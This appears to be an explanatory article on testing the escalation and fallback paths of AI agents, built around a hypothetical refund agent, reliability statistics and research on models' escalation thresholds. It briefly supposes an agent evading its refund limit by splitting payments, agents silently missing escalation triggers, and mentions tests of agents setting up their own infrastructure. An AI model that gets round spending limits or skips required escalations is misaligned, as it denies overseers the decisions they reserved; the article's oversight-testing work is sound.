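# Testing the fallback and escalation paths that capable AI systems rarely use

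## What a fallback path is, and why better systems use it less

A fallback path is the route through an automated system for cases the system should not settle by itself. An AI agent, meaning a language model with tools that let it act as well as write, normally carries out a request from start to finish. Sometimes it should instead stop and ask a person, or pass the case to someone with more knowledge or authority. The fallback path is everything that has to work from then on, including what that person does with the case. As the main route improves, the fallback path is used less, so a fault in it can go unnoticed for a long time.

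Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to handle refunds by chat. The agent can pay out up to 200 dollars on its own. A person must approve any larger refund, and any refund where the shop's records contradict the customer. A customer asks for 900 dollars back on a camera, but the warehouse scale recorded the returned parcel at 60 grams, too light for a camera. This request is a trigger, meaning a situation in which the agent should stop acting alone.

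The agent's possible next steps have different names. Abstention means only declining, as when the agent tells the customer that it cannot decide on this refund. Deferral leaves the decision to another decider, which here is a member of the refunds team and elsewhere might be a stronger model. A handoff transfers the case and its context to the receiver, which is the person, team or system that takes over. Escalation is the general term for stopping to ask, defer or hand off. The differences matter because an agent that only abstains leaves the customer with a closed chat window and no decision.

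The agent can make two kinds of mistake. If it pays the 900 dollars, that is a missed escalation, because it reached a trigger and carried on alone. If it asks a person to decide on a 15-dollar refund for a torn T-shirt, which the rules clearly allowed it to pay, that is a false escalation.

### Four links

For the camera case to go right, four things have to happen in sequence. First, the agent has to notice the trigger by reading the parcel's weight and recognizing that a camera weighs more. Second, it has to decide to stop. An agent could notice the 200-dollar limit and still get round it with five payments of 180 dollars. Third, it has to hand the case over, so that a ticket arrives in a queue somebody reads, with the order number, the weight and anything the agent has already promised the customer. Finally, the receiver has to open the ticket in time, understand it, and have the authority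 to pay or refuse.

These links sit in series, so one broken link defeats the path however good the others are. Safety engineers measure a standby system by its probability of failure on demand. For a fallback path, that is the chance that the path fails somewhere, given that a trigger has occurred. Write n for the probability that the agent notices, d for the probability that it decides to stop once it has noticed, h for the probability that the case then arrives intact, and r for the probability that the receiver deals properly with a case that has arrived. Then:

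probability of failure on demand = 1 − (n × d × h × r)

If all four are 0.95, the product is about 0.81, and the path fails on roughly 19 of every 100 triggers. If h is zero because the ticket queue no longer exists, the path fails every time, even when the agent's judgement is flawless. The product can never exceed its smallest factor, so a high score on one link only sets an upper limit on how reliable the whole path can be. An evaluation that checks whether a model chose to stop measures n × d but not h or r.

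### How a path decays when nobody uses it

A latent fault has no visible effect until something uses the faulty part. Jacob Gabrielson, an Amazon engineer, described how fallback code collects such faults in *Modes Considered Harmful* (2006), an essay that began on an internal company blog. Gabrielson's example is a program that sends messages to another service and, when that service is down, writes them to disk to send later. If the other service is reliable, the disk-writing code can go unused for months. Even if the programmer tested it carefully when writing it, six months later the disk may be nearly full, a configuration file may be missing, or a colleague's small change elsewhere may have broken it. Gabrielson calls this code rot, though the code itself may not have changed.

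The refund path could fail in the same way at many points. The shop may have merged the team that owned the ticket queue into another one in the spring. The agent's login for the ticketing software may have expired without anyone noticing, since no ticket was due that month. Or the one manager with authority over large refunds may have left, while the contact list still carries the old name. In *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, a later article for AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, Gabrielson adds that by the time rarely used code fails, the engineers who wrote it have probably forgotten how it worked, so the repair takes longer.

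The receiving end of a fallback path can also weaken from disuse, and OpenAI has described a mild case among its own staff. *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's September account of how its researchers use coding agents, reports that several teams used to hold office hours where researchers could bring experiments that would not run. Agents proved good at this kind of troubleshooting, attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions so that it could work on other improvements. Posts in one of the main internal support channels also fell. OpenAI reports no harm from these changes, and the team's choice looks sensible. Still, a researcher whose agent gets stuck on an unusual problem may now find fewer colleagues with recent practice at helping.

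The agent's own part of the path, noticing and deciding, does not fall out of use the way a ticket queue does, because the same model handles the ordinary work all day. It can change overnight, though, when the shop moves to a new version of the model.

### The Amazon outage of about 2001

The AWS article also describes a fallback that did more damage than the failure it was meant to cover. Around 2001, Amazon's retail website began showing an up-to-date shipping speed next to every product. The site then had only two layers, web servers and databases, and the shipping data was in a supply chain database, so the web servers had to query that database directly. The database could not keep up because traffic was heavy and some pages listed 25 or more products, each with its own shipping speed.

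The team therefore put a cache on each web server, as a separate process that kept copies of the answers. This worked well. The team also planned for the cache to fail. A few lines of code got the shipping speed from the cache if it was healthy and from the database otherwise.

That arrangement worked for some months. If a single cache had failed, it would have added only one server's queries to the database's load, which the database could presumably have handled. Then all the caches failed at around the same time. Every web server followed its fallback rule and queried the database directly, and the load locked the database up completely. The web server processes were stuck waiting for the database and could not serve any other pages, so the whole website went down. Amazon's fulfilment centres, the warehouses that pack and ship orders, depended on the same database, so they also stopped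 worldwide until engineers fixed the problem.

Without any fallback, customers would have seen product pages with no shipping speeds. Gabrielson's AWS article points out that the team had built the cache because the database could not carry the traffic, yet the fallback sent that traffic to the database. A simple test that switched off one cache would probably have missed this, because the fallback would have worked. The fault appeared only when many machines failed together.

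The refund agent could fail the same way. If the shop's order records go offline, the agent can no longer check what customers say happened, and every refund chat triggers escalation within the same minute. A desk staffed for a few dozen tickets a day then receives thousands. Marc Brooker, another AWS engineer, describes the general pattern in *Some risks of coordinating only sometimes*. Scattered single failures happen constantly in a large system, so ordinary operation keeps testing the response to them. Failures that strike many parts together are rare, and by the time one happens, the system has usually grown since anybody last tried the response. Brooker adds that the weakness is partly economic, because spare capacity that is rarely used is tempting to cut. This applies to the people on a refund desk at least as well as to servers.

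Gabrielson concludes that Amazon should mostly avoid fallbacks or else keep them running all the time. A shop cannot drop its refund desk, however, because it wants a person to make some of these decisions however good the agent becomes. Gabrielson acknowledges that fallbacks like this are sometimes necessary outside software. When an airport's display boards go dark, for example, staff need to write flight times on whiteboards, even though that is a terrible system.

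### Less use as agents improve

The best public numbers on how often people step in come from coding agents, which write and run software. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) covers Claude Code, the company's coding agent. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate doubled on the hardest tasks that Anthropic's staff gave it, and the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

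The two figures are less closely matched than they appear, because the success rate covers only the hardest class of task, while the intervention count is an average per session. Claude itself sorted the tasks by difficulty and judged which had succeeded. Interventions are also a broader category than escalations, since they include a person breaking in unasked. Still, the direction is as expected, and newer figures agree with it. OpenAI estimated in November that in October 2026 agents finished, without human intervention, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. At Anthropic, Claude led 26% of AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according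 to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026). Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision.

But people also give better agents harder work, which tends to push use of the fallback path back up. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Anthropic found that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) estimates what each session's work would cost on a freelance marketplace. By that measure, the average session's value rose 27% between October 2025 and April 2026. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% in the same period.

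In an invented example, an agent asks a question in 4% of simple tasks and 9% of complex ones. If a fifth of its tasks are complex, it asks in 5% of them overall. If users come to trust it and three fifths of its tasks are complex, it asks in 7%, although it has become no worse at anything. Harder assignments can thus restore some of the triggers that competence removed. The restoration looks partial so far. OpenAI found in September that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months had needed at least one intervention, but its November estimates show that the share of successes in that range without intervention is rising even so. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise cannot be attributed to capability alone.

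Some triggers do not depend on the agent's skill. When Anthropic sorted the reasons why Claude Code stops, 12% of the stops were requests for missing credentials or access, and another 11% were requests for approval before an action. A more capable agent would still lack those credentials. If the refund agent learns to resolve conflicting records, those cases will stop being triggers once the shop changes its rule to match. The 200-dollar limit, however, applies regardless of the agent's skill until the shop changes it.

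### Fewer triggers, or fewer responses to them

Escalations can fall because fewer cases need a person or because the agent misses more of the cases that do. Say the shop handles 10,000 refund requests a month, 200 of them triggers, and the agent escalates 190 and misses 10. After an update, the refund desk receives 95 cases a month. Triggers may have halved to 100 because the agent can now read courier records that used to need a person. In that case, it still escalates 95% of them and misses 5 a month. Or there may still be 200 triggers, and the new version escalates fewer than half of them and misses 105. The desk receives 95 cases either way, so a manager who takes the fall as a sign of progress could be badly wrong.

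Data from real coding sessions suggest that when an agent rarely asks questions, this is only weak evidence that it rarely has reason to. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected about 18,000 sessions between developers and coding agents. Users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7% of the Claude Code turns analysed, while agents asked for clarification in 3.4%. Most of that gap is probably not missed escalation, because many corrections concern taste, such as a preference for a shorter name, and developers wouldn't want an agent to stop and ask about each one. Other corrections look like cases where the agent could usefully have asked. In one session, a user complained that a list of cards appeared too slowly, the agent adjusted the wrong animation, and the session ended with nothing saved.

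Counts can also fall for reasons that have nothing to do with the agent's judgement. In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default on several Claude Code plans so that an automated classifier checks each action, replacing prompts that asked the user for approval. Users had been approving 97% of those prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A count of approvals will drop steeply after that date because the setting changed. An agent that handles escalations before they reach a human can also lower the count. In *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026), a team of agents translated six programs into another programming language and raised 125 escalations. Another agent, standing in for the user, resolved 96 of them, and the other 29 reached the human.

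In coding, a person is often watching, which helps expose the misses. In the survey behind *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57% of developers said they watch an agent's output and step in when needed. Where nobody watches, it is harder to tell whether a run with no reported problems actually went well. Gorman (2026), in *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?*, argues that many of the long unattended runs people boast about are unnoticed failures. Gorman's evidence is mutation testing, which makes small deliberate changes to a program to see whether its tests catch them. In Gorman's experience, it usually shows a high chance that the code is broken without its owners knowing. This is one practitioner's account, without counts, and the success rates at OpenAI and Anthropic make it implausible that every quiet run is a hidden failure. The argument fits the refund agent well,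 though, since a customer who wrongly receives $900 has little reason to complain.

To tell the two causes apart, the shop has to count triggers without relying on the agent's own stops. It could have a person review a random sample of 500 refunds that the agent settled alone. The reviewer should find about five missed escalations if the agent has stopped responding to triggers, and most likely none if the triggers really have halved.

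## How little can be learned by waiting for real cases

When triggers are rare, waiting for real ones and counting how many go wrong reveals little about whether a fallback path works. A decent path seldom fails, and with few triggers the count grows so slowly that the agent will probably have changed before the count is large enough to be useful. Waiting is still the simplest method, since it takes almost no work and involves the real agent, the real queue and the real refund team.

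### The zero-failure bound

Call the path's probability of failure on demand q. If triggers are independent of one another, n of them in a row all go right with probability (1 − q)^n. A path that fails on one trigger in ten would still get through ten in a row about 35% of the time, so ten clean triggers are weak evidence against it. It would get through 29 in a row less than 5% of the time. The usual method is to pick a small probability α, often 5%, and reject every q that would have produced the clean record less often than that. The largest q that survives satisfies (1 − q)^n = α. So, with confidence 1 − α:

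q ≤ 1 − α^(1/n)

*A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020) derives this bound and a slightly more cautious approximation, ln(1/α)/n. At 95% confidence, ln(1/α) is ln 20, or about 3, so the bound is roughly 3/n.

To show with 95% confidence that q is below 1%, the shop needs 299 clean triggers, because 0.99^299 is just under 0.05 and 0.99^298 is just over it. For a much larger shop that runs the refund agent on 100,000 requests a month, the wait depends on how many of those requests are triggers.

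| Triggers among tasks | Triggers a month | Wait for 299 (q below 1%) | Wait for 2,995 (q below 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 9 days | 3 months |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 3 months | 30 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 30 months | 25 years |

These waits assume a record with no failures, which even a good path may not achieve. A path that fails on one trigger in 200 fails half as often as the 1% target allows, yet it has only a 22% chance of handling 299 triggers without a failure. If the shop decides in advance to tolerate one failure, it needs 473 triggers. The general method for records with some failures is the Clopper-Pearson interval, which GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) use in *CORE-RL* to certify control software that they can query but not inspect. They keep the runs independent by resetting their simulator before each one, which a shop that waits for real customers can't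 do.

The 95% describes the rule, not this particular path. If a path's q is 1% or more, a team using the rule would accept it at most one time in twenty.

### Changes that restart the count

A clean record applies only to the version of the path that produced it. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) defines an agent by its prompt, tools, model and the logic that connects them, and treats a change to any of these as a reason to test again. Its example is an agent that routes 93% of support tickets correctly on Monday but 71% on Wednesday, because the provider updated the model without telling anyone. If an agent's tendency to stop can shift in the same way, 299 clean triggers under the old model bound q only for that model.

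Engineers faced the same question about repaired software. A repair can introduce a new fault, which could be worse than the old one by any amount. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, conclude that the only way to gain confidence in a repair seems to be a long run without failures after it. Replacing a model is usually a much bigger change than a repair. If the shop replaces its model every three months, then at 1 trigger in 1,000 the 299th clean trigger arrives just as the version goes out of use. At 1 in 10,000, there are about 30 triggers per version, and 30 clean ones show only that q is below about 10%. Waiting longer doesn't help, because the count restarts with each version.

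This is a little too strict, since the record of earlier versions is surely some evidence. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a way of building a system has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer began with no opinion about it, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Five good model versions in a row would give the sixth a 6 in 7 chance of being good, which is encouraging but too low to justify skipping the testing. The formula also assumes that the sixth version resembles the first five in the ways that matter, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure similarity between software products.

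The alternative is to rerun a set of test cases at every change. Bhardwaj calculates that detecting a drop of 10 percentage points in an agent's success rate takes about 100 runs per scenario. With 50 scenarios and complex runs at $5 to $15 each, one check would cost $25,000 to $75,000. In Bhardwaj's experiments, stopping once the answer was clear reduced the number of runs by 78%. But a test that looks for 10-point drops is coarse when the target is 1%.

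Even if the system stays the same, the mix of triggers can change. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, work through a case with 3,000 clean tests spread over five kinds of demand. One kind is so rare that it gets only six of the tests. As long as real demands arrive in the same proportions, the bound on q is about 0.1%. If the rare kind grows from 0.2% of demands to 10.2%, the bound rises to 4%, though no test has failed. This happens because six clean tests can't rule out a failure rate of up to 39% on that kind of demand, and 10.2% of 39% is 4%. Running 300 extra tests on the rare kind in advance would have held the bound to about 0.2%. For the refund agent, the rare kind might be parcels with the wrong weight, which would become more common if a fraud ring discovered the trick.

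### Misses that nobody sees

The zero-failure bound also requires somebody to notice every failure, a condition listed in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety systems. Bishop and Povyakalo point out that nuclear engineers can meet this condition fairly easily, because every simulated incident should end with the reactor shutting down. A missed escalation has no such sign, because the refund team reviews only the tickets it receives and a case the agent never raised has no ticket.

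If the shop takes its triggers from the refund team's records, it counts only cases that the agent has already noticed, decided to escalate and handed over. So 299 well-handled tickets are evidence only about r, the receiver's link. Comparing the agent's log of escalations with the team's log of tickets would add evidence about h, the handoff.

To find misses, someone has to review tasks that the agent handled without escalating. Suppose triggers occur in 1 in 10,000 tasks, or ten a month, and the agent misses two of them. Its q is then at least 20%, twenty times the target, but the two misses are among roughly 100,000 unescalated tasks. The chance that m random reviews contain no miss is (1 − 0.00002)^m, which falls to 5% when m is about 150,000, or a month and a half of the agent's entire output. At three minutes each, the reviews would take 7,500 hours, assuming that reviewers recognize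 every miss they see.

For the smaller shop, a random sample of 500 was enough. Here, 500 reviews a month would have about a 1% chance of finding a miss in any given month, and reaching a 95% chance would take 25 years. An agent that misses one trigger in five could therefore easily pass many monthly audits in a row.

Reviewers could do better if they knew where to look, for instance at the cases where the agent was least confident. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how well an agent's confidence distinguishes its successes from its failures. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task in two benchmarks, and asked each agent afterwards how confident it was. They then paired successes with failures and measured how often the success had received the higher confidence. Newer models generally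 do better on this measure on τ-bench, which simulates customer service with refunds and bookings, but not on GAIA, a set of open-ended research and file-handling tasks, where some of the latest models do worse.

The τ-bench result is mildly encouraging for a refund desk, although it comes from 26 tasks. The agent's confidence would also be a poor guide to cases where it never noticed anything odd. Importance sampling and splitting, two statistical methods for rare events, can make a targeted search far more efficient than random review if the tester has some idea where the misses are.

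### The classical limits

Two papers from 1993 examine how much testing can show about the reliability of software in aircraft and nuclear plants. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) starts from a typical aviation requirement that the chance of failure during a ten-hour flight be at most one in a billion. A system that just met this requirement would fail about once in 10 billion hours. Running one copy until it failed would take more than 1.1 million years on average, and running 10,000 copies at once until the first failure would still take 114 years.

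A second model that checks every refund for missed triggers could be worth having, but the shop can't multiply the two models' miss rates to work out how often both will miss the same trigger. If each misses 1 trigger in 100, multiplying gives 1 in 10,000, which is right only if the misses are independent. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, found that testing can't justify that assumption for programs that separate teams write to the same specification. Suppose each program fails once in 10,000 hours and two of them fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and an engineer who took that as proof of independence would overstate the system's reliability several hundredfold. In an experiment they cite, researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and joint failures were much more common than they would be if the programs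 failed independently. Two language models trained on similar text may well miss the same triggers too.

Butler and Finelli's estimate of a million years of testing applies to a flight computer that handles ten inputs a second, but they allow one exception, for systems that rarely receive input. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to the same reliability target takes about 16 days. They set such systems aside because real-time software is rarely like this, but the software parts of a fallback path come close, since they wait for occasional triggers. The protection system at Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in Britain, went through 5,000 simulated demands to support a claim of q below 0.1% at 99% confidence, for which the formula requires about 4,600. Realistic tests that involve people, such as the staff of a refund desk, take longer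 than a tenth of a second per case.

Littlewood and Strigini asked what a clean record should lead a reasonable person to expect. If an observer starts with no opinion and sees a system run for some period without failure, the odds are even that it will run for the same period again without failure. After 299 clean triggers, then, a team with no other information should give about even odds that the next 299 will also be clean. The same record can be reported as a failure rate "below 1% with 95% confidence", which sounds more reassuring.

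Other evidence can reduce the number of clean triggers needed. In the simplest version of Littlewood and Strigini's model, prior belief counts in the same way as clean running time. If the shop's earlier evidence is worth 200 clean triggers, it needs only 99 more, but the 200 is hard to justify. In their example, an observer who wants to claim a median time to failure of a million hours after testing for a thousand essentially has to believe the claim already. They considered development methods, formal proofs and records of similar products as grounds for such belief, and judged that a combination would help, but not by the several orders of magnitude that aircraft software required.

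A target of 1% is far less extreme, and a computer can run 299 simulated cases in an evening. The 1993 limits are therefore a much stronger argument against waiting for real cases than against testing. Looking back after twenty years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) rejected the common reading that they had set a fixed numerical limit. They wrote that faster computers had made very large simulated tests feasible, so the doubt was now whether the test setup and the judge of each result could be trusted.

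### Testing the links separately

A shop that can't collect enough whole cases can test the four links one by one. Testing this way also leaves less to redo when the model changes, because the ticket queue and the refund team stay the same and their clean tests still count.

Bishop and Povyakalo's 2020 paper shows how to combine such tests without assuming that the links fail independently. For links in series, the bound is ln(1/α) divided by the number of clean tests on the least-tested link. With 299 clean tests on each of the four links, 1,196 in all, the shop can claim a q of about 1% for the whole path. The figure is 1% rather than 4%, even though any one link could have a failure rate of 1%, because if all four did, the chance of 1,196 clean tests would be about 6 in a million.

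The least-tested part of an escalation path can limit what the tests show about the whole path. The shop could send 10,000 dummy tickets through the queue overnight and give the agent 1,000 prepared chats, but perhaps put only 30 realistic cases in front of the manager who approves large refunds. The bound for the whole path is then about 10%, however many tests the other parts get. *Optimising the reliability that can be claimed for a software-based system* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2022) gives a method for dividing a fixed number of tests among the parts of more complicated systems. For a plain series, the best division is equal, so the 10,000th dummy ticket adds nothing to the claim while the manager has seen only 30 cases.

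### Clean tests from prepared states

When testing one link separately, the tester chooses where the test starts. To test whether the agent notices a false parcel weight, for example, the tester writes a chat that contains one. In real use, the agent might encounter the false weight forty messages into a conversation, after it has promised the customer the money.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, October 2026) analyses this gap for a different kind of test. Developers who want to know whether an agent could carry out a dangerous task, such as setting up its own infrastructure, sometimes divide the task into milestones. They start the agent from a prepared state before each milestone and see whether it gets past. A clean result means that the agent never succeeded. In 2024, for example, Phuong and colleagues reported that two of Google's Gemini 1.0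 models had failed all ten runs at each of four milestones.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate how many attempts in real use those 40 clean results would cover, if the agent's chance of completing the whole task must stay below 1%, at 97.5% confidence. An attempt is one try at one step. If every failed step sends the agent back to the beginning, the results cover at least 169 attempts, or 185 by a computer-assisted proof. If the agent keeps its progress, they cover 10, because each step then has to work only once and the agent no longer needs four successes in a row. The refund agent that gets round its 200-dollar limit with five smaller payments keeps its progress, because every payment that goes through stays paid.

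Both answers depend on what the paper calls the transport assumption. For a dangerous task, this means the agent is never more likely to pass a step in real use than from the prepared state, whatever has happened before. For a fallback path, the equivalent is that the agent fails no more often on real triggers than on prepared ones. The tests do not check the transport assumption, and more clean runs from the same prepared states would not check it either. It can fail if real situations differ from the prepared ones or if the agent improves from one attempt to the next.

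Multiplying the success rates of separate steps can also mislead if several steps depend on the same hidden condition. Suppose two steps each succeed 10% of the time, but always together, because both depend on one setting. Someone who tested them separately would expect both to succeed 1% of the time, when the true figure is 10%. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite research in which estimates built up from milestones were similarly lower than agents' actual success rates on whole tasks.

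### When rarer triggers mean less harm

Someone might fairly object that none of this matters much, because if triggers are so rare that nobody can collect 299 of them, a faulty path will seldom do any damage. The answer depends on three numbers:

expected loss per task = trigger rate × probability of failure on demand × cost per failure

Say a failure costs the shop 900 dollars and q is 1%. At 1 trigger in 100, the shop has 1,000 triggers a month, so it expects ten failures and a loss of 9,000 dollars. At 1 in 10,000, it has 10 triggers and an expected loss of 90 dollars. Even if the neglected path got worse until it failed every time, the loss would only return to 9,000 dollars. So the objection is largely right as long as the cost per failure stays the same.

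The shop can put an upper limit on its expected loss without knowing the trigger rate or q. After T months without a failure, it can rule out an average of more than about 3/T failures a month, at 95% confidence. The expected monthly loss is therefore at most 3/T times the cost of a failure, which after three months is 900 dollars. This works only if the shop would have noticed a failure, which is doubtful for missed escalations. The limit is also useful only if a failure costs little. If one failure would cost 2 million dollars, the limit after three months is 2 million dollars a month, and lowering it to 10,000 dollars would take 50 years without a failure.

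The cost per failure will probably rise as assignments grow. If triggers become a hundred times rarer while the sums at stake grow from 900 to 90,000 dollars, the expected loss is unchanged. If q has also risen from 1% to 10% through disuse, the expected loss is ten times higher. A hundredfold rise in stakes would be unusual, and the 27% rise that Anthropic estimated for coding sessions wouldn't offset a large fall in triggers. The risk lies in cases where an agent moves to a different kind of work, such as from refunds to supplier contracts.

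Errors can also do more harm when the same work is done without supervision. Rabanser and colleagues note that a human reviewer catches many of an agent's errors before they take effect, while an unattended agent's errors take effect at once. They recommend stricter reliability requirements as autonomy grows. The shop also can't count on q falling as models improve. Over the 24 months of releases that Rabanser and colleagues studied, accuracy rose a great deal, but their combined score for consistency, robustness and predictability improved only slightly. On τ-bench, violations were less common in the newest models, but wrong charges and refunds were still the most frequent kind. The study covers two benchmarks and no model released after mid-2026, so later models may have done better.

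Finally, the formula can mislead when triggers arrive together. If the shop's 120 triggers a year are spread evenly and q is 1%, they produce about one failure, or roughly 1,100 dollars of expected loss. But if all 120 arrive in the same hour because the order records have gone offline, and the team can decide only 30 before the customers' cases expire, the other 90 fail and cost 81,000 dollars. The yearly trigger count is the same, but q rises from 1% to 75% because it depends on how many other triggers are waiting.

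When triggers come in clusters, the count of clean triggers also overstates the evidence, since 299 triggers from three outages are closer to three tests than to 299. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows how to calculate a cautious bound from failure-free tests when the assessor doubts that they were independent. An assessor with serious doubts should expect to need more clean triggers than the table gives, and so to wait longer.

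## How an agent decides to escalate, and how training changes the habit

A shop that tests its fallback path one step at a time can begin with the two steps that happen inside the agent, noticing a trigger and deciding to stop. Some triggers need almost no judgement, such as the 200-dollar limit, where the agent only has to compare two numbers. In many other cases the agent has to judge how likely it is to be right, and how sure it needs to be depends on how much harm a mistake or an interruption would do.

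### The cost threshold

Suppose that checking a case takes 5 dollars' worth of a refund worker's time, and that a wrong decision on a small refund costs the shop 20 dollars. If the agent is right with probability p, acting alone costs (1 − p) × 20 dollars on average, while asking always costs 5. The two are equal at p = 75%, so the agent should ask whenever p is lower. Write c_l for the cost of escalating (l for labour) and c_w for the cost of a wrong action. The agent should escalate when:

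p < 1 − c_l/c_w

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove that this threshold alone minimizes the expected cost, as long as the agent's estimate of p is correct. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If an error costs four times as much as an escalation, the threshold is 75%, and if it costs ten times as much, the threshold is 90%. On the 900-dollar camera, an error costs 180 times as much as the check, so the agent should act alone only if it is more than 99.4% sure.

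The idea is much older than language models. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) connects it to the reject option, a form of abstention that lets a classifier decline to label an input, and cites a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on the trade-off between errors and rejections. Learning to defer, a line of research from about 2018, adds an expert who takes the rejected cases, and jointly trains the system's predictions and its rule for passing on cases.

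The simple rule assumes that the expert is always right, but Shaikh's version allows for mistakes. If the expert is right with probability q, the threshold becomes q − c_l/c_w, so it falls from 75% to 65% when a refund worker is right 90% of the time. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) goes further and sets the threshold on the probability that help would improve the result. An agent may be very unsure whether a customer is lying, but asking the refund worker won't help if the worker can't tell either.

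### Overconfidence, and why accurate agents are hard to calibrate

In practice, the agent can only estimate p. An agent is calibrated if its estimates match its accuracy, so that it is right in 80% of the cases where it is 80% confident. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that overestimating p by some amount has the same effect on the agent's behavior as lowering its threshold by that amount.

Overconfidence does more damage when the stakes are higher. Suppose the refund agent is overconfident by 5 percentage points. On a small refund, such as one for a T-shirt, it now acts alone even when its true probability of being right is as low as 70%. At 70%, acting alone loses 6 dollars on average, and a check would have cost 5. On the camera, it acts alone down to 94.4%, where the average loss is 50 dollars and a check would still have cost 5.

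To correct the bias, the shop has to compare the agent's confidence with its errors, but an accurate agent makes few errors. In 10,000 reviewed refunds, an agent that is right 80% of the time makes 2,000 errors, while one that is right 99.5% of the time makes 50. Those 50 are spread over all levels of confidence, and the accurate agent also has few cases near the threshold. If 40 cases fall between 70% and 80% confidence, the shop can measure accuracy there only to within about 13 points either way, which is not precise enough to detect the 5-point bias.

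Shaikh derives a limit with the same dependence. In a simplified model, the worst-case error in an agent's estimate of its own success shrinks with the square root of the amount of data from successful or failed runs, whichever is scarcer. Failures are scarcer for a good agent, so if its accuracy rises from 80% to 98%, it needs ten times as many runs for the same guarantee.

The refund team's records also lack the cases that the agent never raised. Kiyani and colleagues therefore have the agent ask for help at random in a small share of the cases where it would otherwise act alone, and use the results to adjust its threshold. In four applications, including medical diagnosis and household planning, the model asked for help much less often with this method than when it decided for itself, and it missed about as many occasions when asking would have been useful, or fewer. Most of the random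 questions are false escalations, so collecting this information takes up the shop workers' time.

### The thresholds models already have

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured the point at which eight models from four families switch from acting to escalating when they aren't told the costs. The main tests used four sets of recorded decisions and outcomes: whether guests kept hotel bookings, whether a lender approved loans, whether readers found Wikipedia comments toxic, and which of two films a viewer preferred. In the first turn of each test, the model read a case and made a prediction. In the second, it saw that prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate.

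In most runs the model also received an accuracy signal, such as a statement that a simple rule based on credit scores predicts 91% of loan approvals. The researchers varied this figure, fitted a straight line to the escalation rates, and used it to estimate the accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time. They call this accuracy the model's implicit threshold. The cost rule converts each threshold into the cost ratio for which it would be correct.

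| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost ratio that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

A threshold over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half of its cases even with perfect accuracy. The straight line is a crude summary, since some models' escalation rates went up and down as accuracy rose, but the spread between models is far too wide to come from the fitting alone. Model size doesn't explain the spread either. The larger Qwen model escalates more readily than the smaller one, while GPT-5-mini escalates less readily than the smaller GPT-5-nano. If the refund shop replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5-nano to save money,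 its refund desk might receive several times as many cases with the same instructions.

The same experiment gives an indirect measure of confidence. Without the accuracy signal, a model relies on its own estimate of its accuracy, which the researchers inferred by finding the signal that would have produced the same escalation rate. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). Averages can hide large errors in individual conditions. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but its estimate was 38 points too low in one loan condition and 27 points too high in one toxicity condition.

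A model's confidence in its own accuracy was largely separate from its tendency to escalate. Mixtral 8x7B gave the highest estimate of its own accuracy, 97%, but still escalated most of its cases. An organization therefore has to measure both on the kinds of cases it handles.

### What prompting and fine-tuning changed

The researchers then told two of the models that a wrong action is four times as bad as an escalation. Under that ratio, a model should act only if its chance of being right is above 75%, and otherwise escalate. The researchers also tested the models with more room to reason before answering. The table shows how often each model's choices matched the 75% rule.

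| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy signal only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| With the cost ratio | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| With more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| With both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

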